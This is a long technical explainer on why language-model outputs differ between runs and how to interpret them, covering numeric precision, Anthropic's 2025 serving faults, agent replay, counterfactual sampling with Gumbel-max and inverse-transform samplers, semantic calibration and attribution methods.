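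Changing only the number format can change most of the texts a model produces. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical texts, but between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts in the two formats, depending on the model and task. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts gave different texts. In 30 of these, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the point where the texts split.

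Rounding can create such ties. If two logits should be 20.05 and 20.02, BF16 stores both as 20, and the software has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. FP16 stores them as 20.047 and 20.016, which keeps their order. Among the prompts that diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matching points in prompts that agreed. A typical logit differed by about 0.026 between formats. The toy model's gap of 1 is about 40 times as large, so rounding is very unlikely to make greedy decoding produce "Sydney".

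Du and colleagues reduced the disagreement by recalculating the final layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for most models, but it didn't help at batch sizes of 8 or more. Using FP32 for more of the network lowered agreement from 63% to 44% in one test, so more precision in part of the calculation doesn't guarantee a closer match.

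Many of these differences have little effect on the result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of a set of programming problems, but for 97.6% of the problems its two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. But on mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong. Someone auditing a system needs to reproduce the logged tokens themselves, and Du and colleagues point out that a copy of the system running in another format may not be able to, even if each copy is perfectly repeatable.

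Averages over many sampled outputs are much less sensitive to rounding. Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs on AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7, and the reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. New random draws alone could cause a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points in such an average, so these figures don't show that rounding added any variation. A numerical record is often unnecessary for estimating how well a model performs, though it matters for explaining one text.

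### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Software faults support this view better than rounding does, because they can produce outputs that the model should almost never give. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a misconfiguration on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

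Another fault broke the selection of the most probable tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some operations ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so the token with the highest probability could differ between them. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a fault in approximate top-k, a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. It should make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and models it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes that it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

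If such a fault removed "Canberra" from the toy model, the probability of "Sydney" would rise from 0.237 to 0.665. At temperature 0, the decoder would choose "Sydney" every time. Someone who knew only the model's intended distribution would think this output was impossible, since greedy decoding should choose "Canberra".

The stray Thai characters present the same problem. Anthropic typically uses a top-p threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which should remove most tokens as improbable as these. Attribution on a working copy of the model would explain logits that the faulty server didn't use, and fresh draws from a working server would almost never reproduce the characters. The faulty server's actual sampling distribution does explain the output, as a defender of the probabilities-and-settings view can point out, but that distribution has to come from a record of the faulty run because nobody can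 derive it from the intended model and settings.

Replaying the request later might not help either, because the top-k fault behaved differently depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The best evidence would have been a log from the original run, with the leading logits, the tokens that survived truncation and the random number at each step. Such a log takes far less space than everything a replay needs, and it would probably have exposed both faults.

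The remaining fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A useful record therefore also has to identify the server. But keeping detailed records reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, which made the faults harder to find. Its standard tests also missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

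### Agents and the outside world

An agent uses a model's output to take actions, so one draw can change much more than the text. Hydari and Iqbal describe each round of an agent's work with three equations:

- action: A = Parse(Y)
- observation: O = E(A; current environment)
- new state: S′ = Update(S, Y, A, O)

The software turns the output Y into an action A, such as a database query. The environment E returns an observation O, which the software adds to the state S for the next round. The state includes the conversation, any retrieved material, the available tools, and facts about the environment such as the time and the contents of files.

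Suppose a customer disputes a refund, and a support agent can either look up the order or pass the case to a person. One token can determine which it does. If the agent looks up the order, the database result goes into its next input and affects every later token. If it passes the case on, it never receives that result, so the two runs may end up using entirely different information.

Fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page or database from changing, or prevent a timeout. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend replaying agents with saved inputs and recorded tool results. The record should also include the parser version, because a new version might turn the same output into a different action. An agent may act differently than it did in an earlier run simply because an order has shipped since then, even if the random numbers are the same.

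Recorded results cover only the actions the agent took. If someone changes a token and the agent then makes a different query, the record contains no reply to that query. Working out what would have happened requires a copy of the database as it was at the time or a simulation of it, and a simulated reply may be wrong.

### What outsiders can infer

Users of a hosted model see few of these details, but they can sometimes infer the truncation settings. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues used prompts with many plausible answers, such as requests for random nouns or adverbs. Under top-k, the first token can have at most k values, so the number of different first tokens observed is a lower bound on k. They tested this on four open models, each with 100 values of k between 1 and 500. The average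 error was between 0.9 and 2.3.

To tell top-k from top-p, they compared prompts that have many plausible answers, such as adverbs, with prompts that have fewer, such as months. Top-k allows the same number of tokens for both, but top-p allows more when the model spreads its probability more widely. To estimate p, they counted the different answers and added up the probabilities that a known model gave to that many of its top candidates.

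For ChatGPT in late 2022 and early 2023, four prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. When asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. The estimate from the die prompt used 115 answers, and a given number has only a 0.3% chance of never appearing in 115 fair rolls.

The missing numbers show that the answers weren't uniform, but they don't show that top-p removed those numbers. The later experiments on random numbers found that tuned models often have very uneven logits even without truncation. Ippolito and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 as the known model and could not check their estimate against ChatGPT's real settings. They also warn that stored answers, reused seeds or a mixture of servers could look like truncation. Even a correct estimate doesn't reveal the random number or the batch behind any one output, because it only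 describes settings that many outputs share.

### Does a replay explain anything?

A critic can object that a replay reproduces an output without helping anyone understand it. Someone who replays the "Sydney" run gets "Sydney" again but still doesn't know why the network gave that token a logit of 2. The record contains the weights and inputs that determine the logit, but nobody can understand the result by reading billions of multiplications.

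Parts of the record are still easy to understand. The random number explains why this run differed from most others, and a candidate list without "Canberra" would point to a fault. Exact replay also makes experiments more reliable. Suppose a researcher deletes a word from the Feynman prompt at temperature 0 and gets a different text. On the ordinary server, this would be weak evidence that the word mattered, because the unchanged prompt already produced 80 different texts. With exact replay, the unchanged prompt always gives the same text, so the deletion must have caused the difference. The researcher still needs other methods to find out how.

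The objection does show that a record alone is not enough, and often much of it is irrelevant. For example, the random number generator's state explains almost nothing about why the tuned Gemma model answered 17, because that answer was nearly certain. A detailed record is most useful when several tokens had a real chance of being sampled, when two logits were nearly tied, or when someone suspects a fault.

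Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic generation itself, arguing that a language model represents a distribution of outputs and that forcing one output per prompt hides its variability. In their experiments, tests with a single greedy output underestimated both what models can do and how easily they fail. For example, rare dangerous answers may appear only after many samples.

This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy output, but exact replay doesn't require greedy decoding. With batch-invariant software, a researcher can draw 1,000 outputs at temperature 1, each with a different seed, and repeat every one. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise", and removing the effects of batch size helps with that. They also accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits.

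They are right that a record of one run leaves out what other runs produced. If someone recorded one of the eight runs that produced "New York City", the record could show how rounding led to those words, but not that 992 other runs produced "Queens, New York".

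## Does the answer depend on how the randomness is modelled?

Suppose the toy model drew "Sydney" at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The probability that it would still have answered "Sydney" at a temperature of 0.5 has at least four defensible values, from 0.067 to 0.494. All of them use the same token probabilities, which anyone can calculate at both temperatures, and they differ only in what they assume about the random numbers.

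### Four answers for "Sydney"

On the fresh-draw view, the original run is irrelevant, so the answer is the ordinary probability of "Sydney" at a temperature of 0.5, which is 0.117.

Gumbel-max sampling keeps each token's noise. "Sydney" beat "Canberra" in the original run, so its noise was higher by more than 1, the gap between their logits. A temperature of 0.5 doubles that gap, so "Sydney" now needs a noise lead of more than 2. "Melbourne" and "a" fall further behind "Sydney" and can't overtake it. The runs that give "Sydney" at both temperatures are therefore the ones that would give "Sydney" if "Canberra" had a logit of 4 and the other logits stayed at 2, 1 and 0:

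P("Sydney" at both temperatures) = e² / (e⁴ + e² + e + 1) = 0.112

The probability of "Sydney" at a temperature of 1 is e² / (e³ + e² + e + 1), or 0.237. Dividing one by the other cancels e². The two denominators differ by e³(e − 1), and e³ is 0.644 of the original denominator, so

P(still "Sydney") = 1 / (1 + 0.644(e − 1)) = 0.475

In inverse-transform sampling, the randomness held fixed is a single number between 0 and 1. With the tokens in the order "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne", "a", the interval for "Sydney" runs from 0.644 to 0.881 at a temperature of 1 and from 0.865 to 0.982 at a temperature of 0.5. Only numbers between 0.865 and 0.881 give "Sydney" at both temperatures, and they make up 6.7% of the interval at a temperature of 1.

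However, the order of the tokens is arbitrary. If "Sydney" comes first, its interval runs from 0 to 0.237 at a temperature of 1 and from 0 to 0.117 at 0.5. The shorter interval lies inside the longer one, so the answer is 0.117 / 0.237, or 0.494.

| Assumption | "Sydney" at temperature 1 | "Sydney" at temperature 0.5 | Still "Sydney" at 0.5, given "Sydney" at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh draw | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
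| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.475 |
| Inverse-transform, "Canberra" first | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Inverse-transform, "Sydney" first | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.494 |

### Why more outputs don't help

Someone who collected a million answers at each temperature would find the same shares of "Sydney" under every row of the table. Each answer comes from one temperature, so the answers don't show what the same noise would have produced at the other. Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable, because several models fit all the possible data equally well but give different values for it.

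Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, use a separate noise variable for each set of conditions and describe the missing information as the dependence between these variables. The known probabilities determine each variable's own distribution, but not how the variables relate to one another. If they are independent, the original draw gives no information about the alternative, and the answer is the same as for a fresh draw. If they are always equal, the same random number is used under both conditions, as in inverse-transform sampling. Even a deterministic program could behave as the fresh-draw view describes if it calculated its seed from the prompt and the settings, because changing either would in effect produce new random numbers.

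Beckers uses an example with only two possible outputs to show how much the answers can differ. To add numbers to that example, suppose a model answers "yes" to prompt A 30% of the time and to prompt B 50% of the time, and it has just answered "yes" to A. Would it have answered "no" if given B instead? Each possible state of the noise fixes the model's answers to both prompts, and the table shows two ways of dividing up the states.

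| What the noise would produce | First division | Second division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" to both prompts | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Yes" to A only | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Yes" to B only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "No" to both prompts | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both divisions give the right percentages for each prompt. Under the first, every run that said "yes" to A would have said "no" to B, so the probability is 1. Under the second, it is 0. A fresh draw gives 0.5. (The first division works only if the two probabilities of "yes" add up to no more than 1, a condition that Beckers doesn't mention.)

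Counterfactual stability determines the answer in this case. "Yes" is more likely under B than under A, so a run that produced "yes" for A must also produce "yes" for B, as in the second division. With three or more possible outputs, stability usually allows several answers.

### Where 0.35 and 0.65 come from

Beckers takes an example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025). Under the actual conditions, the results 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the draw gives 1. Under the changed conditions, a fresh draw gives 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel-max, reusing the noise from the actual draw, gives them with probabilities of 0.35, 0 and 0.65.

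The difference arises because 1 won originally, so the totals for 0 and 2 were both lower than its total, which makes very high noise for either of them unlikely. The change raises the log-probability of 2 by ln(0.6/0.3) and that of 0 by ln(0.4/0.3), giving 2 an advantage of about 0.4. With ordinary noise, 2 would win 60% of the time with that advantage. When very high noise is unlikely, the two totals vary less, so 2 wins 65% of the time with the same advantage.

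The shift disappears in the average over every result that the original draw could have had.

| Original result | Its probability | 0 after the change | 2 after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Lally and colleagues consider the figure of 0.65 unreasonable. They argue that because 0 and 2 were equally likely at first and neither occurred, the draw gives no evidence about which of them would have come out after the change. Beckers likewise calls the shift towards 2 a bias that the observation does not justify.

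The objection holds when nobody knows which sampler a system uses. But if the system uses Gumbel-max, 0.65 is correct, because 65% of its runs that produced 1 would have produced 2 under the changed conditions.

### The case for Gumbel noise

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a theory of human choice. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people choose as if each option had a fixed strength plus random noise, and the option with the highest total won. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available, a property that softmax has.

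In Thurstone's model, a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every logit and picks the largest total. A theorem shows that such a sampler can reproduce the softmax probabilities for more than two tokens only if the noise is Gumbel noise. (Thurstone used normally distributed noise, which doesn't give exactly these probabilities.) So anyone who accepts the model gets a unique answer, which is 0.475 for "Sydney".

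The theorem is sound, but it is no evidence that a particular program works as Thurstone described. Inverse-transform sampling produces the same probabilities without adding noise to the logits. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice of mechanism as an appeal to precedent and accept that others are possible.

Stability is a better argument for Gumbel-max. If a change raises the logit of "Melbourne" from 1 to 2 and leaves the others alone, inverse-transform sampling with "Canberra" first shortens that city's interval from a length of 0.644 to 0.560. A run whose random number was 0.6 then switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney", although neither city's logit has changed. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) points out that with fixed Gumbel noise, raising one option's log-probability can only help that option and hurt the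 others. Under Gumbel-max, the only possible switch here is therefore to "Melbourne".

Gumbel-max also doesn't require the vocabulary to be ordered. Ravfogel and colleagues reject inverse-transform sampling mainly because its counterfactuals depend on the arbitrary numbering of the tokens. The answers of 0.067 and 0.494 show how much that numbering can matter.

The third defence is usefulness. Chatzi and colleagues suggest that a writer might want to change a few words of a model's answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Gumbel-max is good for this, and shared noise can also reduce the number of answers needed to compare two models. For either purpose, it doesn't matter whether the original software used Gumbel noise.

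### What stability leaves open

Haugh and Singal argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. In their example, untreated patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and treated patients with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose an untreated patient has the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows this patient to have the "bad" outcome under treatment, because the probability of "bad" is the same with treatment while the probability of "better" is lower. Gumbel-max gives the "bad" outcome a probability of about 0.06, although it should be 0.

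Few people have comparable knowledge about tokens, so this failure may be rare in language models. A more serious problem is that many samplers satisfy the stability rule. Michael Oberst and David Sontag, who introduced the rule in 2019, left open whether Gumbel-max was the only model that satisfied it, and Haugh and Singal showed that it isn't. In the temperature example, both inverse-transform samplers happen to switch only to tokens that stability allows when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5. Three samplers therefore satisfy the rule for this change, yet they give 0.067, 0.475 and 0.494.

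Haugh and Singal would therefore calculate the lowest and highest answers that any acceptable model could give. In their method, stability is an optional constraint, and so is the requirement that a better treatment never leads to a worse outcome. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) takes the same approach and finds that such constraints often narrow the range considerably.

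Lally and colleagues add a requirement called counterfactual monotonicity. A result that occurred must be at least as likely after the change as it would be in a fresh draw, and a result that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely. In their three-valued example, this restores 0.4 and 0.6. It rules out 0.067 for "Sydney", because that is lower than the fresh-draw probability of 0.117. But 0.067 is correct for a program that uses inverse-transform sampling with "Canberra" first. Like Gumbel noise, monotonicity is a plausible assumption that can be false of the program that produced the text.

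They also compared the approaches on simulated decisions, such as crossing a grid with dangerous squares and treating sepsis. One method chose actions using Gumbel-max counterfactuals, while a more cautious method chose the actions with the best worst case across all the causal models that satisfied both stability and monotonicity. In the sepsis simulation, the average worst-case reward was 1,660 for the cautious method and −85 for Gumbel-max. This is a weak test because the cautious method is designed to maximise worst-case reward. In one of the sepsis cases, the Gumbel-max choices earned more on average.

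In the less predictable of two grids, the lowest and highest possible probabilities were 0.646 apart on average with no assumptions. Assuming stability narrowed the gap only to 0.638, and adding monotonicity narrowed it to 0.552. However, Gumbel-max came close to the true average reward when Lally and colleagues averaged over many observed paths. As in the three-valued example, the choice of noise affects individual cases much more than averages.

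### When truncation breaks the guarantee

Top-k and top-p further weaken the argument from stability. Suppose the toy model runs with top-k set to 2 and the same noise as in the earlier replay, where "Sydney" won with a total of 3.5 against 3.2 for "Canberra". If the logit of "Melbourne", whose noise is 0.4, rises from 1 to 2.5, "Melbourne" replaces "Sydney" as the token with the second-highest logit. Top-k then removes "Sydney", and "Canberra" wins with 3.2 against 2.9 for "Melbourne".

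The sampled token changed from "Sydney" to "Canberra", although the logits of both stayed the same. Both probabilities shrank by the same factor in the model distribution, so stability should have prevented the change. Without truncation, "Sydney" would have been sampled again.

Ravfogel and colleagues treat truncation as part of the deterministic computation before the draw. On that reading, the rule applies to the sampling distribution, where the probability of "Sydney" has fallen to zero, so the rule is not violated. But we can then learn much less from it about how changes in the logits affect the output.

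Chatzi and colleagues ran their comparison with inverse-transform sampling partly in response to Haugh and Singal. Replays with this sampler had lower similarity, which confirms that the choice of sampler matters for whole texts as well as single tokens. The comparison can't show which sampler gives the right counterfactuals, because each replay was correct for the sampler it used. It also used only one order of the vocabulary, and another order could have produced different texts.

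### Conclusions that hold for every sampler

Some answers don't require any choice of sampler. Write p for the probability of the drawn token under the actual conditions and p′ for its probability under the changed ones. Without further assumptions, the formulas of Lally and colleagues put the probability that the token would have stayed the same between these limits:

- lowest: (p′ − (1 − p)) / p, or 0 if that is negative
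- highest: p′ / p, or 1 if that is greater than 1

The changed conditions produce "Sydney" in only 11.7% of runs, so at most 11.7% of all runs can produce it both times. The upper limit is therefore 49.4%, because 11.7% of all runs is 49.4% of the runs that originally produced "Sydney".

The next table gives these limits for the temperature change and the two prompt changes from the earlier examples, along with the narrower range that remains if one accepts both stability and monotonicity.

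| Change | Any sampler | With stability and monotonicity | Gumbel-max | Fresh draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0 to 0.494 | 0.135 to 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.117 |
| "Australia" blanked out | 0 to 0.258 | 0.061 to 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.061 |
| "capital" blanked out | 0 to 1 | 0.530 to 1 | 0.856 | 0.387 |

Without the word "Australia", at least 74% of the runs that produced "Sydney" would have produced something else, whatever sampler the software uses. This follows from the probabilities of "Sydney" with and without "Australia". The claim that most "Sydney" runs would still have produced "Sydney" without "capital" is much weaker because it depends on the sampler. Blanking out "capital" made "Sydney" more likely overall, but some sampler that matches the model's probabilities would have produced something else in every one of those runs.

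If a change made the drawn token much less likely, we can tell from the probabilities alone that it would have changed the token in most runs. We can tell from them that most runs would have kept the token only if p′ is greater than 1 − p/2. For "Sydney", whose original probability was 0.237, the probability after the change would have to be above 0.88. If p and p′ are both 0.95, at least 94.7% of the runs would have kept the token.

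### What would settle the question

If the operator knows the sampler and stored the noise, the answer for a particular run is definite. For instance, the earlier replay of the "Sydney" run at a temperature of 0.5 gave "Canberra", so the probability that this run would still have produced "Sydney" is 0. If the operator knows the sampler but didn't store the noise, the answer is only a probability, such as 0.475 or 0.067.

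This affects how to interpret the two main studies of same-noise counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues sampled with Gumbel-max, so their replays show what those runs would have done. Ravfogel and colleagues used ordinary sampling and inferred Gumbel noise afterwards, so their counterfactuals describe the original runs only if the sampling routine was equivalent to Gumbel-max.

A user who can't inspect the sampler may still be able to test which method it uses by running the same prompt with the same seed at both temperatures, and repeating this with thousands of seeds. Among the pairs that gave "Sydney" at a temperature of 1, about 47% should give it again under Gumbel-max and about 7% under inverse-transform sampling with "Canberra" first. This works only if the seed fully determines the noise and the system otherwise repeats exactly. It would take many pairs to tell 0.475 from 0.494.

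Even when the sampler is fully known, the right question depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a lower temperature would have prevented one bad answer needs the sampler and the noise from that run. Someone choosing a temperature for future use needs only the two ordinary probabilities, 0.237 and 0.117, because future runs will have new noise. An auditor who must defend a claim about a past run of a closed system should give the range from 0 to 0.494, because any single figure within it would depend on an assumption that nobody outside the company can check.

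## Do token probabilities show what the model meant?

Those figures show how likely the same token was to come out again. Someone who received the answer "Sydney" probably cares more about whether the model would have named the wrong city again, in whatever words, and why. Logits don't show this directly, because the network scores tokens, and the same claim can start with different tokens.

People act on claims, but a token's probability can be a poor guide to how likely the model was to make the claim in which it appears. People who explain outputs from logits can reasonably point out that the decoder draws tokens rather than claims, and that anyone with the logits can check a token's probability exactly, whereas a claim has no probability until someone decides which texts make it.

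### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and a model can reply in only four ways, with these invented probabilities.

| Reply | Probability | City named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra." | 0.2 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney." | 0.4 | Sydney |

Canberra appears in 60% of the model's sampled replies, but that probability is split among several wordings, so "Sydney." is the most probable single reply. Each reply starts with a different token, which determines the rest, so greedy decoding always produces "Sydney."

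The token probabilities in a correct reply are just as misleading. In "It's Canberra.", the token "It's" has a probability of 0.2, and "Canberra" then has a probability of 1 because no other city can follow. The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 as an answer, but neither token has that probability. A tool that highlights improbable tokens would highlight "It's", which affects only the phrasing.

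Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the problem worse, reducing the replies naming Canberra to a total of 43% and raising "Sydney." to 57%. The lower temperature favours the answer with fewer wordings here, although people often lower it to get a model's preferred answer more reliably.

Contrastive explanations have the same problem. The logit of "Sydney" exceeds that of "Canberra" by ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. If we instead group all the tokens that lead to each city, the log-odds favour Canberra by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

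### From surface forms to semantic entropy

Researchers first met this problem in multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. If a test offers only "Canberra" and "Sydney", the model above gets the question wrong, with 0.2 on "Canberra" and 0.4 on "Sydney", because the other two correct wordings aren't among the options.

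One remedy divides each option's probability by the probability it has in the same kind of task without the question. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.2 after the question, but 0.04 and 0.01 after a bare "The answer is". Dividing gives 10 for "Sydney" and 20 for "Canberra", so the correct answer scores higher. This compensates for probability that went to other wordings of the same answer without identifying those wordings, but it could pick the wrong answer if the probabilities without the question were different.

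*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by subtracting the probability of each listed string from the total probability of all its synonyms, then adding up the differences. The result here is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The paper also shows that the competition can't change which option wins if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Here those strings have 0.4 and the gap is only 0.2, so the competition can change which option wins.

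Some tokens are only different spellings of the same word. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) calculates the probability of a word such as "red" by adding the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out longer ways of giving the same answer.

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024 as a way to detect unreliable answers, applies to longer texts. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups instead of the individual texts.

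The four replies have an entropy of 1.33 nats, equivalent to 3.8 equally likely replies. Grouped by meaning, they have an entropy of 0.67 nats, equivalent to about two equally likely answers. The difference is uncertainty about wording. (An outcome distribution groups continuations in a similar way, but from a point partway through a text.)

### Do the probabilities match how often models are right?

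A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite strong evidence that base models are usually calibrated for the next token. That is useful in a multiple-choice test, where one letter is the whole answer. They wanted to know whether the same holds for meanings, and tested it as follows:

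1. Give the model five worked examples and a question, and sample 50 replies at temperature 1.
2. Reduce each reply to a short answer, using text-matching rules for most of the mathematics and a second language model for the rest.
3. Take the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence.
4. Check, across many questions, whether that confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

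In symbols, the probability of a meaning k is the total probability of all the texts z that express it:

P(k) = Σ p(z), over every z that means k

They ran more than 650 such evaluations on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

| Version of the model | Answering directly | Reasoning first, on mathematics |
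| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in one word or a full sentence, and small models did as well as large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty for choosing between that answer and the others is

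−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the penalty to 0.673. Training should produce such an easy improvement, but only if the network can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. It has to make the adjustment at the first token, before the wording is determined.

This explains why reasoning can make a model poorly calibrated. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out. When base models reasoned about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. To test the explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

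The theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after training that rewards preferred answers instead of predicting text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version further trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred, was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated. Most people use models that have had some preference training, so a probability of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being right.

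Even good calibration gives little information about a single sampled answer. These tests measured confidence in the most common meaning, which in the example would be "Canberra", not a sampled "Sydney". Calibration is also averaged over questions, so a model that gave its most common answer 60% on every question and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence would never distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. The tests also used temperature 1, and changing the temperature changes how often each meaning is sampled, as the example showed.

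### Turning a passage into a number

Differences in wording complicate attribution too. Scoring the parts of a prompt requires a number that changes when a part is removed, but the model's output is text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a function that supplies this number a scalarizer. The paper's method, MExGen, removes parts of a document and measures how the number changes. It starts with large units such as sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. In its simplest version, MExGen works like input erasure, scoring each part by how far the number falls without it.

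One scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original output's tokens, given the altered input. The alternatives generate a new output from the altered input and compare it with the original. One measures the similarity of the two texts' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). Another, BERTScore, compares the texts word by word using such vectors, and a third estimates whether one text implies the other. These alternatives need only the output text, so they also work on hosted models that don't return log-probabilities.

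The choice of scalarizer, the function that turns the model's output into a number, can change which parts of a prompt count as important. Suppose a prompt contains "Answer in one word" and the model replies "Canberra." Without that instruction, the probability of this exact reply falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the model writes "It's Canberra." instead. The log-probability gives the instruction a high score of ln 0.9 − ln 0.2, or 1.50. A scalarizer that compares only meaning would give it zero, because both replies name the same city. Explaining why the reply was so short requires the log-probability, but comparing meanings is better for explaining why the model named Canberra.

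Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how much the choice of scalarizer matters by comparing how six of them ranked the same parts of a text. In news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarising model, the rankings from the five text-based scalarizers correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only at 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probabilities. On a question-answering task with another model, the correlations with the log-probability ranking were 0.44 to 0.47.

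The researchers then removed the highest-ranked parts and measured how much the output changed. Each scalarizer generally did best when the test used that same scalarizer to measure the change. Log-probabilities did well whichever one the test used, so the paper recommends them where they are available.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore explained the summaries better, and 35% thought log-probabilities did. The survey measured only what seemed right to the participants, who couldn't see what the model would have done without a given phrase. But BERTScore may also have suited their question better, if they wanted to know where a summary's content came from rather than its exact wording.

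### What people do with token probabilities

Several interfaces show readers the probabilities, often by colouring improbable tokens. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers. Each corrected three faulty programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below about 0.69, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change.

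| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the corrected program passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, but programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. One program needed only an extra "0" deleted to pass the tests. The probability-based highlights did not mark the "0" but did mark correct words such as "class" and "return". A new variable name is often improbable simply because many names would work.

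The edit-based highlights had an unfair advantage because they came from corrections people had already made to the same three programs. They show what useful highlights could achieve, but not how well software could predict edits to new code.

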